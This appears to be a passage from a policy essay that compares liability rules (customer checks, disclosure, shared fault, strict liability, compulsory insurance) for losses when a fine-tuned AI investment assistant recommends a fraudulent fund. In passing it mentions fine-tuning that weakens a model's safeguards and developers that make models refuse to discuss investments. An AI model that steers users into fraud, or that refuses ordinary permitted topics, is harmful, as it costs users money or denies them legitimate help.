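Checking customers would help more if the criminals had set up the fine-tuning firm themselves. Williams and colleagues list such checks among the duties governments could place on developers to stop bad actors from modifying models. The cost looks bearable. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had more than 18,000 customers by the end of 2023. One supplier quoted Meta $20 per check, and at that price verifying 18,000 customers would cost $360,000. Finding out what each customer intends to do would cost much more.

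Criminals could get around the check by buying a genuine company or renting access from one. If one developer turns them away, they can try another or download an open model. Similarly, when ads were blocked in Taiwan, Meta's software moved their budgets to other countries.

### Disclosure only

Under a disclosure rule, the developer might state publicly that it never tested the model on investment advice, and the broker might tell users that the assistant can make mistakes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that take a similar approach to the most powerful models, with requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

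The rule gives firms little reason to prevent the fraud. Published fraud rankings didn't lead many British customers to change banks, and few users would study a broker's AI documents before asking about a fund. Firms can also easily evade the rule by warning that the assistant may be wrong, which is true of every assistant and so doesn't help users judge this one.

Disclosure is more useful alongside a rule that lets users sue. Brown reports research suggesting that the most important safeguard may be a saved copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred. Makers of self-driving vehicles already keep such copies. Without one, the developer's next update could make it impossible to show why the assistant recommended the fund.

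### Shared fault with an easier burden of proof

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, commissioned a proposal from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila. Under it, every firm in the chain would share responsibility if claimants could show that it was at fault. To make such claims realistic, courts would ease or shift the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence. Some harms would fall under stricter rules such as product liability. The Mozilla Foundation had also urged EU lawmakers to consider moving the cost of expert witnesses from claimants to defendants. For someone who has lost £500, one hour of an expert's time could cost as much as she hopes to recover.

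Suppose a court puts 50% of the fault on the broker, 40% on the fine-tuner and 10% on the developer, and the fine-tuner has £50,000. If each firm owes only its own share, the broker pays £100,000, the fine-tuner £50,000 and the developer £50,000. Users recover £200,000 of their £500,000 losses, or 40%. Under "joint and several" liability, which lets victims claim everything from any firm at fault, users would recover the full amount, but the developer would pay £350,000 despite having only 10% of the fault. The proposal gives all three firms a reason to take care and to keep records that prove it, but its value to victims depends heavily on which of these rules applies.

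Under a 2026 Colorado law, developers and deployers bear separate shares of liability, based on their relative fault, when automated decisions lead to discrimination. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for concern about dividing fault in AI cases. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault as jurors would in invented accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% blamed the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the victim or to the person using the AI.

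In the investment case, the users are the victims. If jurors found them 10% at fault for trusting a chatbot, they would lose £50,000 of their compensation in most American states, and all of it in a state that bars claims from anyone partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Participants in their study rarely changed their findings to avoid the effect of such a rule. But the study treated the developer and the deployer as one party, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between them.

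*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes two ways to compensate people when nobody can prove who caused what. One follows the American rules on cleaning up toxic waste, where each contributor must pay its share unless it can show otherwise. The other is a common fund like the US fund for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding on whether the vaccine caused the injury. A fund paid for by AI firms could refund all 1,000 users without a trial, but it would do little to prevent future fraud unless firms with worse records paid more into it.

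### The Ada Lovelace Institute's principles

Brown's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers regulators four principles for dividing responsibility in AI supply chains:

- Transparency concerns what each firm must tell the others.
- Incentivisation concerns who has the best reason to deal with a risk, and how regulators can create one cheaply.
- Efficacy concerns who is best placed to act.
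- Accountability concerns what contracts can settle, and where they fail.

In the investment case, transparency requires the developer to tell the fine-tuner how it tested the model, and the fine-tuner to tell the broker what it changed. Incentivisation could mean requiring the broker to ensure that its suppliers have assessed their risks. Efficacy gives a less clear answer. Brown suggests that when a model runs on the developer's own computers, a regulator could place the main responsibility on the developer, the only party that can change the model. But the cheapest precaution in this case was to check a public list of authorised firms, which the broker could do without changing the model.

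Brown also recalls a 1916 case in which a New York court held that Buick could not sell a car without simple tests of its parts, because neither the buyer nor the dealer could see how the parts were made. The fine-tuner is closest to Buick, since it assembled the finished product from someone else's model. On that view, the fine-tuner should have tested whether the model's safeguards survived the extra training, and the broker, like the dealer, could reasonably have relied on it to do so.

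The principles are a sensible guide for regulators, and a British regulator already supervises the broker. But the principles do not establish who owes the users £500,000 if all three firms have followed them. Contracts may not settle this either, because small deployers have little bargaining power.

### Rules for firms that modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms that change other companies' models. Governments could regulate those firms directly, require the original developers to limit dangerous changes, or make no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary liability law. They favour guidance for now, with a duty on original developers to limit dangerous changes once governments regulate those developers. If evidence of harm builds up, they favour regulating a few modifying firms directly. They admit that there are few proven examples of harm from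 modified models.

Their suggested test for direct rules would probably exempt the investment firm, which weakened a safeguard by accident. The test covers firms that knowingly make a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, or that have other reasons to think their changes create unacceptable risks. If it did apply, the firm would have to register and show that its changes were safe or that it had dealt with the risks. Those requirements are reasonable for someone who removes a model's refusal to discuss chemical weapons, but they are a lot to ask of a firm that fine-tuned a model on a few dozen articles.

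Duties on the original developer would be more effective in this case. The developer could test how easily extra training weakens its safeguards, tell customers which changes are risky, and watch for signs of trouble. Williams and colleagues see an obvious loophole, since the developer could set up a subsidiary to make the forbidden changes.

If the fine-tuner had deliberately removed the safeguard, most people would blame the developer less, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* recommends reducing the developer's liability in such cases. Accidental removal is harder to judge when the developer sold the fine-tuning service.

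### Strict liability for developers

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Under that rule, the developer would owe the users the full £500,000 however careful it had been, so the broker's lack of money would no longer matter to them.

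Suppose the developer earns £20,000 a year from the fine-tuner. If the broker doesn't check the funds, the developer's expected liability is £50,000, so it would have to raise its price or refuse the business. If the broker does check, the expected liability falls to £10,000 and the developer still makes a profit. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a strong reason to insist on the check, provided it can find out whether the broker does it. If it can't, it will probably stop supplying investment assistants, including careful ones.

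The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that providers should bear more liability than operators when they know more about how they tested and trained a system. In this case, the fine-tuner had chosen the articles. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) offers a narrower approach, based on the law for component suppliers. Its factors include whether the supplier should have foreseen the use and how far it took part in what went wrong. A developer that advertised its model to brokers or helped with the extra training would be in a much worse position than one that only sold access.

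The proposals in Congress would not settle the investment case. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, which the investment case does not involve. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws. President Trump's administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on whether the developer or its customer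 should pay.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover the damages that the broker can't pay. At a 10% risk, a policy covering the whole £500,000 would cost about £50,000 a year, before the insurer's own costs. If the broker checked the funds, the price would fall to about £10,000. That £40,000 saving would persuade the broker to spend £15,000 on the check, which the risk of losing its own £100,000 did not. The broker would not buy the policy voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only £10,000 a year, and this is the argument for making insurance compulsory. The same rule could apply to developers, though a large developer can already pay £500,000 without insurance.

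All this depends on the insurer knowing whether the broker makes the check. Brown cites an American review which found that cyber insurers had done little to reduce cyberattacks because they lacked data and expertise and could not carry out rigorous audits on a large scale.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurers to reduce harm most when a catastrophe could hurt people who are not the firm's customers. For smaller product faults, Trout thinks customers already give firms a reason to be careful. The article therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks from the leading AI developers, through a specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly. It would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the recommendation would create a market for such insurance, though the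 recommendation is narrower than an insurer might be expected to want.

By this reasoning, the investment assistant is a poor candidate for compulsory insurance. But the broker's customers can't discipline it in time, because they learn that the fund is fake only after they have paid. Insurance may be worth requiring for such losses so that victims get their money back, even if it prevents few frauds.

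### Objections to making developers pay

Open models are the hardest case. If the fine-tuner had downloaded the model for free, the developer would have earned nothing from it and could not have changed it after the broker's report. A developer facing strict liability for every copy would probably stop releasing models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* suggests two other measures. Developers can test before release how a model behaves after someone has deliberately trained it to misbehave, and companies that host open models for customers can monitor use much as app makers can. Neither measure covers a copy on the fine-tuner's own machine, so there the fine-tuner and the broker are the only firms that can act.

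Small firms would struggle to afford insurance. If the fine-tuner had to insure, a £50,000 premium would exceed the £40,000 a year the broker might pay for the assistant. Williams and colleagues warn that heavy compliance costs could drive such firms out of the market or tempt them to ignore the rules. Economists would reply that a product is better off the market if it causes £50,000 of expected harm a year and is worth less than that in total. If the check is done, it and the premium together cost £25,000, so the assistant stays on the market. The objection about small firms is stronger for fixed costs, such as paperwork, that are the same for careful and careless firms.

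Developers might also become too cautious. They could ban modifications, or protect themselves by storing users' conversations for long periods, which would harm users' privacy. A model that refuses to discuss investments would protect its developer, but some users would then look for tips on social media, where scam ads appear.

The remaining objection is that business would move to suppliers beyond the law's reach. At the Senate hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Brown raises a more practical version for Britain, where deployers will probably be local and many developers foreign. A British broker cannot easily leave, because it needs a British licence to serve British customers, but a developer can stop selling there. The fine-tuner could then switch to a free model from a company that no British court can reach. If that model recommended the same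 fund, users could claim only against the fine-tuner and the broker, which have £150,000 between them.
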